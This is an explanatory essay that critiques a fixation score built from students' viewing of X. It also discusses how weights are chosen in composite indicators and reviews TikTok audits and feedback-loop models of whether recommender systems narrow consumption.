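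## The fixation score that joins the three measures

Wang and colleagues presented their fixation score in November 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on computational linguistics. They argue that psychologists study fixation with case studies, surveys and experiments, which are hard to scale up, and that no earlier method could detect it automatically from online behaviour. Their method assigns topics to everything a person viewed, then turns those topics into one number for each seven-day window.

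### From posts to 300 topics

The vision-language model MiniCPM-V 2.6 writes the topic phrases. Its prompt is to list several key topics in English for each post or video, with no set number. A second model, Sentence-BERT, turns each phrase into an embedding, and the k-means algorithm sorts the embeddings into 300 clusters. MiniCPM-V then names each cluster from a random sample of its phrases, for example 100.

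A post with several phrases can belong to several clusters. Wang and colleagues define p_k as the proportion of interactions assigned to cluster k, but they don't say how to divide a post among its clusters. If each post counts fully in every one of its clusters, the proportions add up to more than 1. If Wang and colleagues instead divide by the total number of phrases, a post with five phrases counts for more than a post with two.

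To choose the number of clusters, they tried 100, 200, 300 and 400, and compared the distance between clusters with the distance within them. The ratio rose from 0.505 to 0.559, 0.597 and 0.622. They chose 300 because the gains became smaller after that, but the gains shrink steadily throughout (0.054, 0.038, 0.025), so 300 is not a clear cutoff. They do not report fixation scores for the other three numbers, although the number of clusters affects all three measures.

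They tested the clusters on two criteria. Topic coherence measures how well a topic's main keywords belong together, and topic diversity is the proportion of keywords that do not repeat across topics. On the X data, clustering with both text and images gave a coherence of 75.6% and a diversity of 88.2%, compared with 77.8% and 75.9% for text alone. They suggest that coherence was slightly lower because some pictures have little to do with the text. These tests show that the clusters are sensible as a set, but they don't measure how often a post is put in the right cluster.

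The researchers acknowledge that both models may have cultural biases and that the method leaves out sound, clicks, comments and viewing time. A post someone scrolled past therefore counts as much as a video they watched to the end.

### The formula

For each window, the method computes normalised entropy (H divided by log 300), HHI and burstiness. Burstiness comes from the gaps between views of the same cluster, combined over all clusters. Min–max scaling then sets the lowest value of each measure to 0 and the highest to 1. With these scaled values, the score is

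F = α(1 − normalised entropy) + β × HHI + γ(1 − burstiness)

where α, β and γ are each one third. A higher score is supposed to mean stronger fixation.

The first term of the formula is misprinted as 1 − R^norm. R stands for recurrence, but the paper never defines R^norm. It does define H^norm, the normalised entropy, and describes the score as a combination of diversity, dominance and recurrence, so the first term must be 1 − H^norm. The only version of the preprint by Wang and colleagues, from September 2025, contains the error.

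The table applies the formula to three people with histories A, B and C. The burstiness values in the table are made up, because the shares don't determine them.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised entropy | 1 | 0.728 | 0.699 |
| HHI | 0.10 | 0.325 | 0.20 |
| Burstiness (made up) | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Normalised entropy, scaled | 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| HHI, scaled | 0 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Burstiness, scaled | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
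| Fixation score | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Score if burstiness counted positively | 0.17 | 0.97 | 0.48 |

Scaling makes each person's score depend on the others in the sample. If a fourth person with an HHI of 0.80 joined, B's scaled HHI would fall from 1 to 0.32, even though B's viewing had not changed. Wang and colleagues do not say whether the minimum and maximum come from all users together or from each user's own windows. In the second case, everyone would reach both 0 and 1 on each measure at some point, and scores would be hard to compare between people.

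### The sign of the recurrence term

The last two rows of the table differ only in the sign of burstiness, and this reverses the order of B and C. The paper is inconsistent about which sign is right. It introduces burstiness as a measure of how clustered a person's returns are and associates clustered activity with compulsive behaviour. This suggests that high burstiness should raise the score, but in the formula it lowers it.

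The instructions to the human annotators match the formula, listing "regular revisit rhythms" as a sign of fixation, as opposed to sporadic bursts. The discussion of the results is inconsistent. It describes low burstiness as "more regular and temporally concentrated" return, although regular and concentrated are opposites on this index. It then treats a typical burstiness of 0.65, which is high, as a sign of fairly strong recurrence.

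The reported distributions allow a rough check of the sign of the burstiness term. Users' normalised entropy peaks at about 0.87 and burstiness at about 0.65, while the fixation score is centred on about 0.2. In the formula as printed, which subtracts burstiness, the entropy and burstiness terms contribute (0.13 + 0.35)/3 = 0.16, and a small HHI would bring the total close to 0.2. With the opposite sign, they would contribute (0.13 + 0.65)/3 = 0.26, which is too high even before HHI is added. This suggests that the researchers subtracted burstiness, though the users at the peak of one distribution may not be those at the peak of another. Anyone who reuses the score should check the sign in the researchers' public code.

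Treating regularity as a warning sign can be reasonable. Goh and Barabási used a related index and found that the heartbeats of patients with congestive heart failure were more regular (−0.82) than those of healthy people (−0.73). But burstiness does not match what the annotators were looking for. Their example of a regular rhythm was a long streak of visits with short gaps, and burstiness does not depend on the length of the gaps. It is −1 whether someone returns every hour or every other day.

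The seven-day window makes the mismatch worse. The chess viewer who watches seven videos in a single sitting that week has a burstiness of −1, the value that adds most to the fixation score. The viewer who has such a sitting every evening has a burstiness of 0.45 over the seven days. The formula therefore treats the single sitting as the stronger recurrence, although an annotator would see only one day of chess there and a seven-day streak for the evening viewer.

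Burstiness is also unreliable for most of the 300 clusters because they contain few views. The average user had about 840 entries a week, or 2.8 views per cluster if each entry has one topic. Burstiness cannot be positive with three views or fewer, and Kim and Jo showed that even random returns tend to give negative values when there are few. A person who occasionally looks at many topics could therefore appear to return to them regularly, which would raise their fixation score. The size of this effect depends on how the method combines the clusters, and the paper states only that it aggregates them.

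### The students and the annotators

The data set contains 1,169,041 viewing records from 163 users of X, all volunteer students from the researchers' own lab. The records cover 212,289 different posts, so each post appears 5.5 times on average. Results from one lab may not hold for other users of X or for other platforms. The researchers note that they have no data on age or gender and know of no public data set on which to test the score.

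Three annotators labelled 30 of the users as "fixated" or "not fixated". They first practised on five other users and discussed their disagreements for half an hour. For each user, they then received a packet covering 30 days, with a timeline of topics, a chart of daily topic shares and a word cloud. They spent about five minutes on each user and wrote a short reason for their decision. The majority vote counted as the correct label.

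The annotators' agreement was 0.524 on Fleiss' κ, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues call this "substantial", but 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate on the most widely used scale. If about 30% of the labels were "fixated", a κ of 0.524 means that two annotators agreed on about 80% of users, compared with 58% by chance. All three would then have agreed on about 21 users and split two to one on the other nine.

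The researchers next looked for the cut-off that best separated fixated users from the others. They divided the 30 users into three sets of ten, chose the cut-off with the highest Youden's J on two sets and tested it on the third. Youden's J is the proportion of fixated users above the cut-off plus the proportion of other users below it, minus 1. They tested each set in turn and repeated this for ten different divisions, for 30 tests in all. The average cut-off was 0.352.

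With this procedure, the combined score had an accuracy of 0.857 and an F1 score of 0.667. The annotators agreed with 85% of its fixated classifications, but it missed about 41% of the users they labelled as fixated.

An accuracy of 0.857 is less impressive than it sounds, because most users were not fixated and classing everyone as "not fixated" would give an accuracy of about 0.67 to 0.77. The paper doesn't give the number of fixated users, but it can be estimated from the other figures. For every fixated user, there were on average 0.41 missed cases and 0.10 false alarms, or 0.51 errors. Since 14.3% of all classifications were wrong, about 28% of users must have been fixated. The same calculation for the other combinations of measures gives 24% to 34%, or roughly seven to ten of the 30 users.

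### Whether combining the measures helps

The researchers repeated the validation with each measure alone and with each pair of measures. All figures are averages over the 30 tests.

| Measures | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity | 0.830 | 0.816 | 0.650 | 0.667 |
| Dominance | 0.830 | 0.797 | 0.672 | 0.679 |
| Recurrence | 0.700 | 0.506 | 0.428 | 0.407 |
| Diversity and dominance | 0.830 | 0.816 | 0.650 | 0.667 |
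| Diversity and recurrence | 0.857 | 0.850 | 0.589 | 0.667 |
| Dominance and recurrence | 0.860 | 0.781 | 0.589 | 0.638 |
| All three | 0.857 | 0.850 | 0.589 | 0.667 |

Dominance alone has the highest F1 and recall, and dominance with recurrence has the highest accuracy, so the full score is not the best on any of these metrics.

The differences are also too small to mean much. The full score's accuracy is 0.027 higher than that of dominance alone, or 0.8 of a user out of 30, and its F1 score is 0.012 lower. Across tests, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.094 for the full score and 0.156 for dominance. Repeating the division ten times adds no information about other people, because every test draws on the same 30 users.

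Wang and colleagues conclude that recurrence is weak alone but contributes when combined with the other measures. Recurrence alone did about as well as classing everyone as "not fixated". Adding it to diversity raised accuracy and precision, but recall fell from 0.650 to 0.589, so the score produced fewer false alarms but missed more fixated users. The sample of 30 users is too small to show whether the combined score is better than a single measure, since a modest benefit could easily go unnoticed.

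### Whether the score measures fixation

Even perfect agreement with the annotators would not show that the score measures fixation, because the annotators looked for the same three things that the score combines. Their instructions were to consider how much of a person's viewing a few clusters took up ("Dominance"), how many different clusters appeared ("Diversity") and how regularly the person returned to them ("Recurrence"). The sample reason given to annotators was a dominant cooking cluster with an 18-day streak.

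The annotators also couldn't judge the users independently, because their packets left out the original posts and showed only the topics that the researchers' own method had assigned. If the method had put travel videos in a cooking cluster, they would have counted as cooking in both the score and the annotators' judgments, so comparing the two would not have revealed the error. The word cloud used only phrases from each user's dominant clusters, which could make anyone's interests look narrow.

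The paper also changes its definition of fixation between the introduction and the annotation task. The introduction describes an obsessive preoccupation that impairs a person's thinking. The annotators, however, were to label a user as fixated if their viewing was sustained, repetitive and concentrated on a narrow subject, which requires neither obsession nor impairment. Meloy and Rahman (2020), in *Cognitive-affective drivers of fixation in threat assessment*, define pathological fixation as a preoccupation accompanied by deterioration in a person's social and working life. Wang and colleagues' data set does not record such deterioration. They did not ask the students whether they were distressed, had trouble stopping or neglected their studies. They acknowledge that the score leaves out emotional signals, but emotional signals in the posts would not show how a student was doing either.

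Of the 163 students, 14 (8.6%) scored above the cut-off. Five were absorbed in sports, four in cooking, two in games, and one each in politics, global affairs and technology. Some of them may have had a problem, but someone who enjoys cooking and watches a lot of recipe videos would look the same in these data.

The share above the cut-off is also much lower than the 24% to 34% that the annotators appear to have labelled as fixated. The 30 users may have been an unusually concentrated group, since the paper does not explain how the researchers selected them. The precision of 0.850 probably does not apply to all 163 students, because false alarms make up a larger proportion of those above the cut-off when fewer people are fixated.

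The diversity values do not suggest that most students had narrow interests. Wang and colleagues describe the typical normalised entropy of 0.87 as moderate and take it as a hint of fixation on a limited set of topics. If this is the value before min–max scaling, it corresponds to exp(0.87 × ln 300), or about 143 effective topics. Even a value of 0.60, near the bottom of the range, corresponds to 31. Some topics overlap, as with the three cooking clusters, so the real variety is smaller, but 143 effective topics is still hardly a limited set.

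The researchers also report that periods of fixation lasted between 7 and 24 consecutive days. The lower figure may be a product of the method, because with a seven-day window, a single day of intense viewing affects the score for seven days in a row. Someone who spent one Saturday watching a cycling race and hardly used X for the rest of the week could appear fixated for a week. A 24-day period is harder to explain this way, since it would take at least four such days.

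### What made the scores rise

Three case studies follow individual students over time. The first student's score was low until July 17, 2024, rose slightly, and then jumped on July 21, as diversity fell and dominance rose. The score stayed fairly high afterwards. The second student's score also rose, and the third's remained stable.

Wang and colleagues attribute the first student's scores to the platform's behaviour. They suggest that X had not yet identified the student's preferences at first, and then began to recommend more targeted content based on clicks and viewing time. They word this cautiously, but they cannot test it with their data, because the records include neither clicks nor viewing time and the study does not compare the student with anyone who had a different feed, such as a chronological one. The student might equally have followed several cooking accounts or searched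 for recipes.

Outside events are another possible cause. Joe Biden withdrew from the US presidential election on July 21, 2024, and "Biden" is one of the most prominent words in this student's word cloud, along with "Culinary" and "Recipes". The match may be a coincidence, since three of the student's five most frequent topics concerned cooking. It was also already July 22 in Beijing when Biden made his announcement, so whether it came before the jump depends on the time zone of the records. If many of the other 162 students' scores also jumped on the same days, a shared cause such as the news or a change to the platform would be likely. If only this student's did, the cause was probably more personal, though it could still be either the student's own choices or the recommendations they received.

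## How the weights in a combined score are chosen

Wang and colleagues give diversity, dominance and recurrence a weight of one third each, explaining that no validated weights existed and that equal ones favour none of the three measures. But equal weights do not give the measures equal influence on who scores high or low, because influence also depends on how much people differ on each measure and how strongly it correlates with the others.

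### Weight and influence

Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, define a component's influence as the average fraction by which the variance of the score would fall if that component stayed fixed. If the score y rises in a straight line with the component x_i, this is the squared correlation between them:

influence of x_i = corr(y, x_i)²

Their example is a dean who averages each professor's marks for publications, teaching and administration. Suppose the marks are uncorrelated, with a variance of 7 for publications and 1 for each of the others. Publications then have an influence of 78%, and teaching and administration have 11% each. (The paper prints 1.6% for these two, but its own formula gives 11%.) The dean can remove this imbalance by standardising the marks, which means rescaling them to the same mean and variance. But correlation can create another imbalance.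 If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, each has an influence of 66%, compared with 23% for publications. The figures total more than 100% because correlated components share some of their influence.

Two components of the fixation score, entropy and HHI, are correlated because both are calculated from the same topic shares. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) calls this double counting, because whatever two collinear components both measure gets the sum of their weights. With equal weights, the shape of the topic distribution therefore counts twice and timing once. *Nation-based peer assessment of Europe's Sustainable Development Goal performance* has a similar imbalance. It weights 166 indicators equally, and the environment gets 34% of the total weight because 57 of them concern it.

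The table shows how a term's influence on a score like this one can differ from its weight. It uses standardised terms and a made-up correlation of 0.9 between the diversity and dominance terms.

| Weights (diversity, dominance, timing) | Correlation of timing with the other two | Influence of diversity | Influence of dominance | Influence of timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 75% | 75% | 21% |
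| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 0 | 46% | 46% | 51% |
| 2/3, 0, 1/3 | 0 | 80% | 65% | 20% |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | −0.3 | 71% | 71% | 4% |

In the third row, dominance has an influence of 65% even though its weight is zero, because it correlates with diversity. Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017), in *Weights and importance in composite indicators*, separate the influence a component has through correlation with other components from the influence it has independently. They predict the component from all the others and calculate how much of the score's variance the unpredicted part explains. In the first row, this part explains only 4% for diversity, and the other 71 points come from its correlation with dominance, whereas all of timing's 21% is independent of the other components.

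The last row shows that a negative correlation can nearly cancel a component. This could happen in the fixation score, because occasional viewing of many topics lowers the diversity term but tends to raise the recurrence term.

Mismatches between a component's weight and its influence are common in published indices. In the 2009 Human Development Index, weights ranged from 11% for school enrolment to 33% each for life expectancy and income, yet all four components had influences between 78% and 84%. Paruolo and colleagues call such weights "little more than cosmetic". In the Sustainable Society Index, two components had the same weight, but one had an influence of about two thirds and the other less than a tenth.

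Changing the weights cannot always give each component the intended influence. The Resource Governance Index, which rates how openly 58 countries manage their oil, gas and mining, gives reporting practices a weight of 40%. Becker and colleagues found that this component had only 30% of the total influence, and that raising its influence to 40% while keeping the others at 20% each would require a negative weight on one of them. Diversity and dominance would have the same problem if their correlation were 0.9 and timing were unrelated to both, because no set of positive weights could make either one more than 1.23 times as influential as the other.

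The split between diversity and dominance still matters for people on whom the two measures disagree. Suppose a score consists only of one minus normalised entropy, with weight a, and HHI, with weight 1 − a. Then

- B scores 0.272a + 0.325(1 − a)
- C scores 0.301a + 0.200(1 − a)

B counts as narrower than C until a passes about 0.81, after which the order reverses. The threshold is this high because B and C differ much more in HHI than in normalised entropy.

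### How one person can change everyone's score

Min–max scaling does not equalise variances, and it makes everyone's score depend on the most extreme users. If HHI ranges from 0.01 to 0.11 and a person with an HHI of 0.51 joins the sample, the scaled value for someone with an HHI of 0.06 falls from 0.5 to 0.1. With a weight of one third, this lowers their fixation score by 0.13, which is a large change when the cut-off is 0.352.

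The newcomer also changes how the original users compare with each other. Their scaled dominance values now run from 0 to 0.2 instead of 0 to 1, so differences between them have a fifth of their earlier effect, as if the weight had fallen from 1/3 to 1/15. If the newcomer leaves the next month, everyone else's score rises again, which looks like narrowing.

Fixed end points avoid this problem. With 300 topics, HHI must lie between 1/300 and 1, and a researcher can scale by these limits regardless of who is in the sample. But most people's values then fall in a small part of the range, so dominance has little influence on the combined score unless its weight is larger. Alternatively, the researcher can take the end points from a first sample and keep them for all later ones.

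Standardising equalises the variances, but Paruolo and colleagues note that it may work badly when a few values are very large, and that it makes scores from different dates hard to compare if the mean and variance change. Ranking people on each measure removes the effect of extreme values, but the OECD points out that it also discards information about levels. If everyone narrowed by the same amount, no one's rank would change.

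The choice of scaling also changes the effect of the weights. If A, B and C are the whole sample, min–max scaling raises the weight at which C overtakes B from 0.81 to 0.85.

### Level and influence in the fixation score

Besides the cut-off of 0.352 for the full score, Wang and colleagues published cut-offs for each measure alone: 0.309 for diversity, 0.053 for dominance and 0.654 for recurrence. These appear to refer to the three terms as the formula adds them, because their averages are close to the published cut-offs for the combinations:

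| Combination | Average of the single cut-offs | Published cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity and dominance | 0.181 | 0.182 |
| Diversity and recurrence | 0.482 | 0.499 |
| Dominance and recurrence | 0.354 | 0.348 |
| All three | 0.339 | 0.352 |

For someone exactly at all three single cut-offs, recurrence makes up 64% of the score, diversity 30% and dominance 5%. These percentages describe the score's level and don't show how much each term contributes to differences between people's scores. For example, if every user had a recurrence term of 0.654, it would add 0.218 to every score without changing anyone's rank.

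The validation results also suggest that a measure's share of the combined score's level is a poor guide to its influence on who scores high. In the score that combines dominance and recurrence, recurrence supplies 93% of the level at the single cut-offs. If recurrence also determined who scored high, the combined score should be about as accurate as recurrence alone. Its accuracy was 0.860, compared with 0.700 for recurrence alone, a difference of about five users out of 30. Dominance must therefore have affected the classifications despite its small values.

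The dominance cut-off of 0.053 is surprisingly low for a scaled measure. If it is a scaled value, the boundary between fixated and other users lies in the bottom 6% of the range, which suggests that a few extreme values stretched the scale. If it is an unscaled HHI, it corresponds to about 19 effective topics.

With six more figures, a reader could directly calculate each term's influence, at least in its linear form. These are the standard deviation of each of the three terms across users and the correlation between each pair of terms. The paper reports none of them. The ± values beside the cut-offs show how much the cut-offs varied between tests, not how much users differed. Studying narrowing would also require the same six figures for changes within a person over time, because a term that differs greatly between people may hardly change from week to week.

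### Ways to choose the weights

The main argument for equal weights comes from the psychologist Robyn Dawes, whose 1979 paper *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* compared them with weights fitted to data. One study used graduate students' test scores, grades and the selectivity of their colleges to predict how professors would later rate them. Equal weights gave a correlation of 0.48 with the ratings. Weights fitted to half of the students gave 0.38 when tested on new cases, and the admissions committee's judgements gave 0.19.

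Fitted weights did worse because they partly reflect chance patterns in the sample. According to Dawes, they need about 15 to 20 observations per predictor to beat equal weights. They did beat them in a study of 861 psychiatric patients with 11 predictors, scoring 0.46 against 0.34 for equal weights. The fixation study has only ten annotated users per measure, so by this argument Wang and colleagues were right not to fit the weights.

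Equal weights are best when each measure's direction is known but there is no outcome to fit, or too little data to fit one. Dawes explains their success by a "flat maximum", meaning that weights near the best ones give almost the same results. This holds only if the measures are standardised and not negatively correlated, and each has the correct sign. The fixation score uses min–max scaling instead of standardisation, and the sign of its recurrence term is in doubt.

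The sign of a weight affects the combined score much more than its exact size. Under the assumptions in the first row of the influence table, doubling the weight on timing relative to the other two gives a score that still correlates at 0.95 with the original. Reversing the sign of timing lowers the correlation to 0.58.

Expert judgement is most useful when people can agree on a clear purpose for the score. In the budget allocation method, each expert distributes, say, 100 points among the components. The OECD considers this method suitable for up to 10 or 12 components, beyond which the task becomes too demanding, so three measures are well within the limit.

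Experts usually think of the points they assign as importance, but in a weighted sum the points act as exchange rates between the measures. *Step 5*, a set of training slides by Kovacic for the European Commission, calls these two meanings "explicit" and "implicit" importance. With equal weights, a rise of 0.1 in the scaled dominance term offsets a fall of 0.1 in the recurrence term. Asking experts whether they accept that trade would be more informative than asking which measure matters most.

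Principal component analysis takes the weights from the correlations between the measures. Its first component is the weighted combination with the greatest variance, given a fixed sum of squared weights. If diversity and dominance have a correlation of 0.9 and timing is unrelated to both, this component weights diversity and dominance equally and gives timing a weight of zero, which discards the only measure that adds separate information. Principal component analysis is more useful for checking how many separate things the measures capture. In this example, two components account for 97% of the variance, so the three measures capture little more than two separate things. Paruolo and colleagues add that such weights are hard to interpret because they do not reflect what the designers of an index consider important.

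Entropy weighting gives more weight to measures that differ more between people. The researcher usually divides each person's value by the total for everyone, computes the normalised entropy of these fractions, and weights the measure in proportion to one minus that entropy. This is suitable when the main aim is to tell people apart, for example to choose whom to interview. But a measure can also vary because it is noisy, as burstiness does when there are few views, and the method then gives it more weight because of the noise.

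The weights from entropy weighting also depend on how a researcher expresses a measure. For A, B and C, diversity gets a weight of 0.80 and HHI 0.20 if diversity is entered as one minus normalised entropy. If diversity is entered as normalised entropy, its weight is 0.12, although both versions contain the same information. *The Use of Information Entropy and Expert Opinion in Maximizing the Discriminating Power of Composite Indicators* (2024) limits implausible weights by having experts set a minimum and maximum for each one.

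Fitting the weights to an outcome is the best method if a researcher has a good outcome measure and data on enough people. For fixation, the outcome could be a separate assessment of distress or impaired daily life. The annotators' labels are a poor substitute, because a score fitted to them would mostly reproduce how the annotators combined the three signs in their instructions.

The overlap between entropy and HHI makes fitting even harder. In an ordinary regression, a correlation of 0.9 between two predictors makes the standard errors of their weights 2.3 times as large as they would be if the predictors were uncorrelated. The fitted score might still predict well, but the two separate weights would mean little.

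### When one measure makes up for another

In a weighted sum, a high value on one measure can compensate for a low value on another. The user with the lowest burstiness gets a recurrence term of 1, which contributes 0.333 to the fixation score. Diversity and dominance together need to add only 0.019 to reach the cut-off of 0.352, so a person with very broad interests could count as fixated mainly because their consumption is regular. Someone with a recurrence term of zero would need diversity and dominance terms totalling at least 1.056 out of a possible 2.

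Whether a high value on one measure should compensate for a low value on another depends on the definition of fixation. Compensation makes sense if either extreme concentration or extreme regularity is a warning sign by itself. If fixation means returning regularly to a narrow range of topics, both concentration and regularity should be present.

A geometric mean limits how much a high term can make up for low ones. It multiplies the terms and takes a root, which is the cube root for three equally weighted terms. Suppose one person has scaled terms of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.9 and another has 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4. Both have an arithmetic mean of 0.40, but their geometric means are 0.26 and 0.39. The Human Development Index changed to a geometric mean in 2010 to limit this kind of compensation. Paruolo and colleagues found that its three components had similar influence after the change, and would have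 under an arithmetic mean too.

Geometric means work badly with min–max scaling because the lowest value on each measure becomes zero, which makes the product zero. With the made-up burstiness values from the earlier comparison, B had an arithmetic score of 0.63 because it combined high concentration with the least regular timing. Its geometric mean is 0, the same as A's, while C's is 0.76. Scaling between fixed end points that no one reaches would avoid these zeros.

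With a geometric mean, a high value on one measure can still partly offset a low value on another. A researcher who wants to prevent this can require each measure to pass its own threshold, but then someone just below one threshold fails however high the other two values are.

### Testing how much the choices matter

A sensitivity analysis shows whether a conclusion depends on the choices made in building a score. The OECD recommends varying the weights, the scaling, the method of combining and the components themselves. To test the effect of the weights, the researcher can draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each component, divide the numbers by their sum, recompute the scores and repeat this 10,000 times.

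With a score that combines HHI and one minus normalised entropy, B would count as narrower than C in about 88% of draws. This is the share of draws, not the probability that B is narrower, and it would be 81% if the researcher drew the weight on diversity directly from 0 to 1 and gave HHI the rest.

The full fixation score gives a different result. With the made-up burstiness values, B scores higher than C in 23% of draws if the sign is as printed, and in more than 99% if it is reversed. A researcher who varied only the weights would miss the effect of the sign, which matters most in this comparison.

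A ranking can stay stable under different weights and scaling and still be wrong, because all the components may measure something other than fixation. The OECD therefore treats a sound definition of the concept as more important than robustness.

Reporting the measures separately avoids the need to choose weights. Becker and colleagues cite an analysis of the Sustainable Society Index which concluded that negatively correlated components should appear side by side instead of in one total. The OECD also recommends breaking a total into its parts, even where combining them is reasonable. For example, Finland and Japan have similar totals on the Technology Achievement Index, 74 and 70, but very different component scores. Finland scores 19 for patents and 100 for university enrolment in technical subjects, while Japan scores 100 for patents and 36 for enrolment.

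For B and C, the breakdown of the fixation score is:

| | Diversity | Dominance | Recurrence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.81 |

C's higher total comes almost entirely from recurrence, whose sign is disputed. On diversity and dominance alone, B scores higher, 0.63 to 0.48.

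## Whether recommender systems make consumption narrower

The argument that recommender systems narrow consumption has two premises. The first is that a feed amplifies whatever its user engages with, so watching a few videos on a topic brings many more. The second is that people consume a narrower range of topics than they would without the recommender. There is good evidence for the first, at least on TikTok. But amplification alone doesn't establish narrowing, because people might have concentrated on the same topics anyway, and the evidence on that is more limited and mixed.

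### Amplification on TikTok

The most direct test of amplification is a sock-puppet audit, in which researchers run artificial accounts and record what a platform recommends. In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran 42 bots in the summer of 2024, each assigned an interest in gaming, food or both. A language model classified every video by its description and hashtags. If a video matched the bot's interest, the bot liked it, rewatched it up to three times and followed its creator. Otherwise, it moved on after watching 5% to 10% of the video. Most bots saw about 3,000 videos in a week.

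Amplification began after 66 videos on average for gaming bots, 93 for bots with both interests and 140 for food bots. For most bots it began within 200 videos, or about an hour and a half of browsing. Over the whole run, gaming made up 67.4% of the gaming bots' videos, and food made up 52.3% of the food bots' videos. Only 2.3% to 3.6% of the videos in the first five gaming runs were about food.

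The bots interested in both gaming and food engaged equally with the two, but a model fitted to their feeds gives long-run shares of 49% for gaming and 18% for food. A feed can therefore show a user more of one interest than another even if the user engages equally with both.

Baumann and colleagues also divided the number of different hashtags each bot had encountered by the total number, counting repeats. This ratio falls in any long run because hashtags start to repeat, so its decline is not evidence of narrowing. Comparing the bots is more informative. Bots with a higher share of matching videos had a lower final ratio, with correlations of −0.92 for gaming, −0.80 for food and −0.71 for both. Differences in how long the bots ran could explain some of this. But of two gaming bots with runs of similar length (1,835 and 1,676 videos), the one with 53% gaming videos had a ratio of 0.30 and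 the one with 66% had 0.28, so the pattern is probably real, though the difference in this case is modest.

The audit has no neutral baseline, because TikTok removed the bots that had no interests. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) includes one, and its use of cloned accounts also made it possible to vary one behaviour at a time. To clone an account, the researchers recorded the data that TikTok's mobile app sent while the account watched videos, then sent matching data from new accounts to give them the same history. In a check, four clones received about as many cooking videos as the original and far more than accounts without a history.

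The experiment covered three topics, cooking, fitness and sports betting, with five runs for each. An account first watched 25 videos from a search on the topic. It then went through 200 videos in its feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. Cooking and sports betting each reached 44.5% of the feed, and fitness reached 38%. In the feeds of accounts that skipped everything, cooking made up 8.5% and the other two topics 1.5% each.

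Kaplan and colleagues next tested whether a user can undo this. In a preliminary test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for clones that kept watching them, 16% for clones that skipped them, and 4.75% for clones that marked them as "Not Interested". This last share was not significantly different from the share in the feed of an account with no history.

In the last phase of the main experiment, some clones started watching the topic again. The topic returned in 11 of 15 runs for clones that had previously skipped it, meaning that they received significantly more of it than clones that kept skipping it. It returned in five of 15 runs for clones that had used "Not Interested". The paper's abstract says topics return when accounts stop signalling disinterest, but these accounts also resumed watching, so the experiment does not show that stopping the signals is enough. It also doesn't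 show that the old interest still influenced TikTok's recommendations, which would require a comparison with an account that started watching the topic at the same time but had never watched it before.

Recommender systems amplify some topics much less than others. For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 accounts that showed interest in flat-earth theory, vaccination, climate change or US politics. Thirty-two of them began with 25 cooking videos and 25 videos on the polarising topic. They then browsed the feed for about an hour a day over 15 days, and watched, liked and bookmarked any video on cooking or on their side of the polarising topic. Videos on the two interests soon made up about 70% of the feed, but nearly all of them were about cooking.

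Another 32 accounts, eight per topic, began with only the polarising topic, though they also watched any cooking videos that appeared. In total, the politics accounts received 5,117 videos on US politics, the flat-earth accounts 735 on their topic, the vaccination accounts 126 and the climate change accounts only six. Cooking eventually dominated every feed except those of the politics accounts. Pecher and colleagues see signs that TikTok suppresses topics prone to misinformation. They argue that popularity alone cannot explain the difference, because hashtags about vaccines are about as popular as those about US politics.

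The last four accounts engaged with both sides of US politics. The share of videos in their feeds that were against right-wing politics rose from about 85% to 90% (from −0.7 to −0.8 on a scale from −1, all against, to 1, all in favour). The researchers note that this may reflect the news at the time. The shift also concerns viewpoints, not the range of topics.

Bots are far more consistent than people. The Washington Post studied real users, collecting the TikTok histories of nearly 900 Americans, which contained 14.8 million videos. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *TikTok's mental health 'rabbit hole'?*, a reprint of the Post's article, reports that it took an average of 2.2 skips to undo the effect of fully watching one mental health video, compared with 1.3 for videos about cats or politics.

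The Post compared how many mental health videos a user saw in the 50 videos before a given video and in the 50 after it. It averaged the differences separately for videos that users watched at least 90% of and for videos that they skipped. The number of skips needed to cancel one view is presumably the ratio of the two averages. For example, if users saw 0.22 more mental health videos after a full view and 0.10 fewer after a skip, 2.2 skips would cancel one view.

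This ratio can be high because each view adds many videos or because each skip removes few, so it does not measure how much of a feed a topic takes up. One woman told the Post that she could not get ADHD videos off her feed, yet only about one in 11 of her videos were about mental health.

The data are also observational. People may watch mental health videos to the end when their interest is growing, and may also search for or like such videos. TikTok would then show them more even if the single view had no effect. A TikTok spokesperson called the method incomplete and said it did not "reflect the reality of how our recommendation system works". The objection has some force because the measure leaves out likes, follows and searches. But the audits, in which researchers controlled these signals, also found strong amplification, though not for mental health in particular.

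### The feedback loop

Amplification could narrow consumption through a feedback loop. The feed shows more of what the user has watched, the user watches more of it because more is available, and the feed adapts again.

A simple model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a feed starts with five topics at 20% each, and the user is 1.2 times as likely to watch a football video as any other video in the feed. If x is football's share of the feed, its share of consumption is

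c = 1.2x / (1.2x + (1 − x))

If the feed never changes, football makes up 23% of consumption. Suppose instead that the feed copies the user's consumption after each round, so c becomes the next x. The odds of football against everything else then grow by a factor of 1.2 per round. They start at 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 and reach 0.25 × 1.2¹⁰ = 1.55 after ten rounds, so football makes up 61% of the feed. After 20 rounds it makes up 91%, although the user's taste has not changed.

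The result is very different if the feed always reserves some space for other content. Suppose one third of the feed keeps the original mix and two thirds copy the user's consumption. Football then settles at 28% of the feed and 31% of consumption. The one-third reserve is close to the share of the gaming bots' videos that had nothing to do with gaming.

The loop can therefore produce anything from a slight shift to near-total dominance, depending on how closely the feed follows past behaviour. The model leaves out changes in taste, though people may tire of football or grow fonder of it the more they watch.

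### Why viewing logs are not enough

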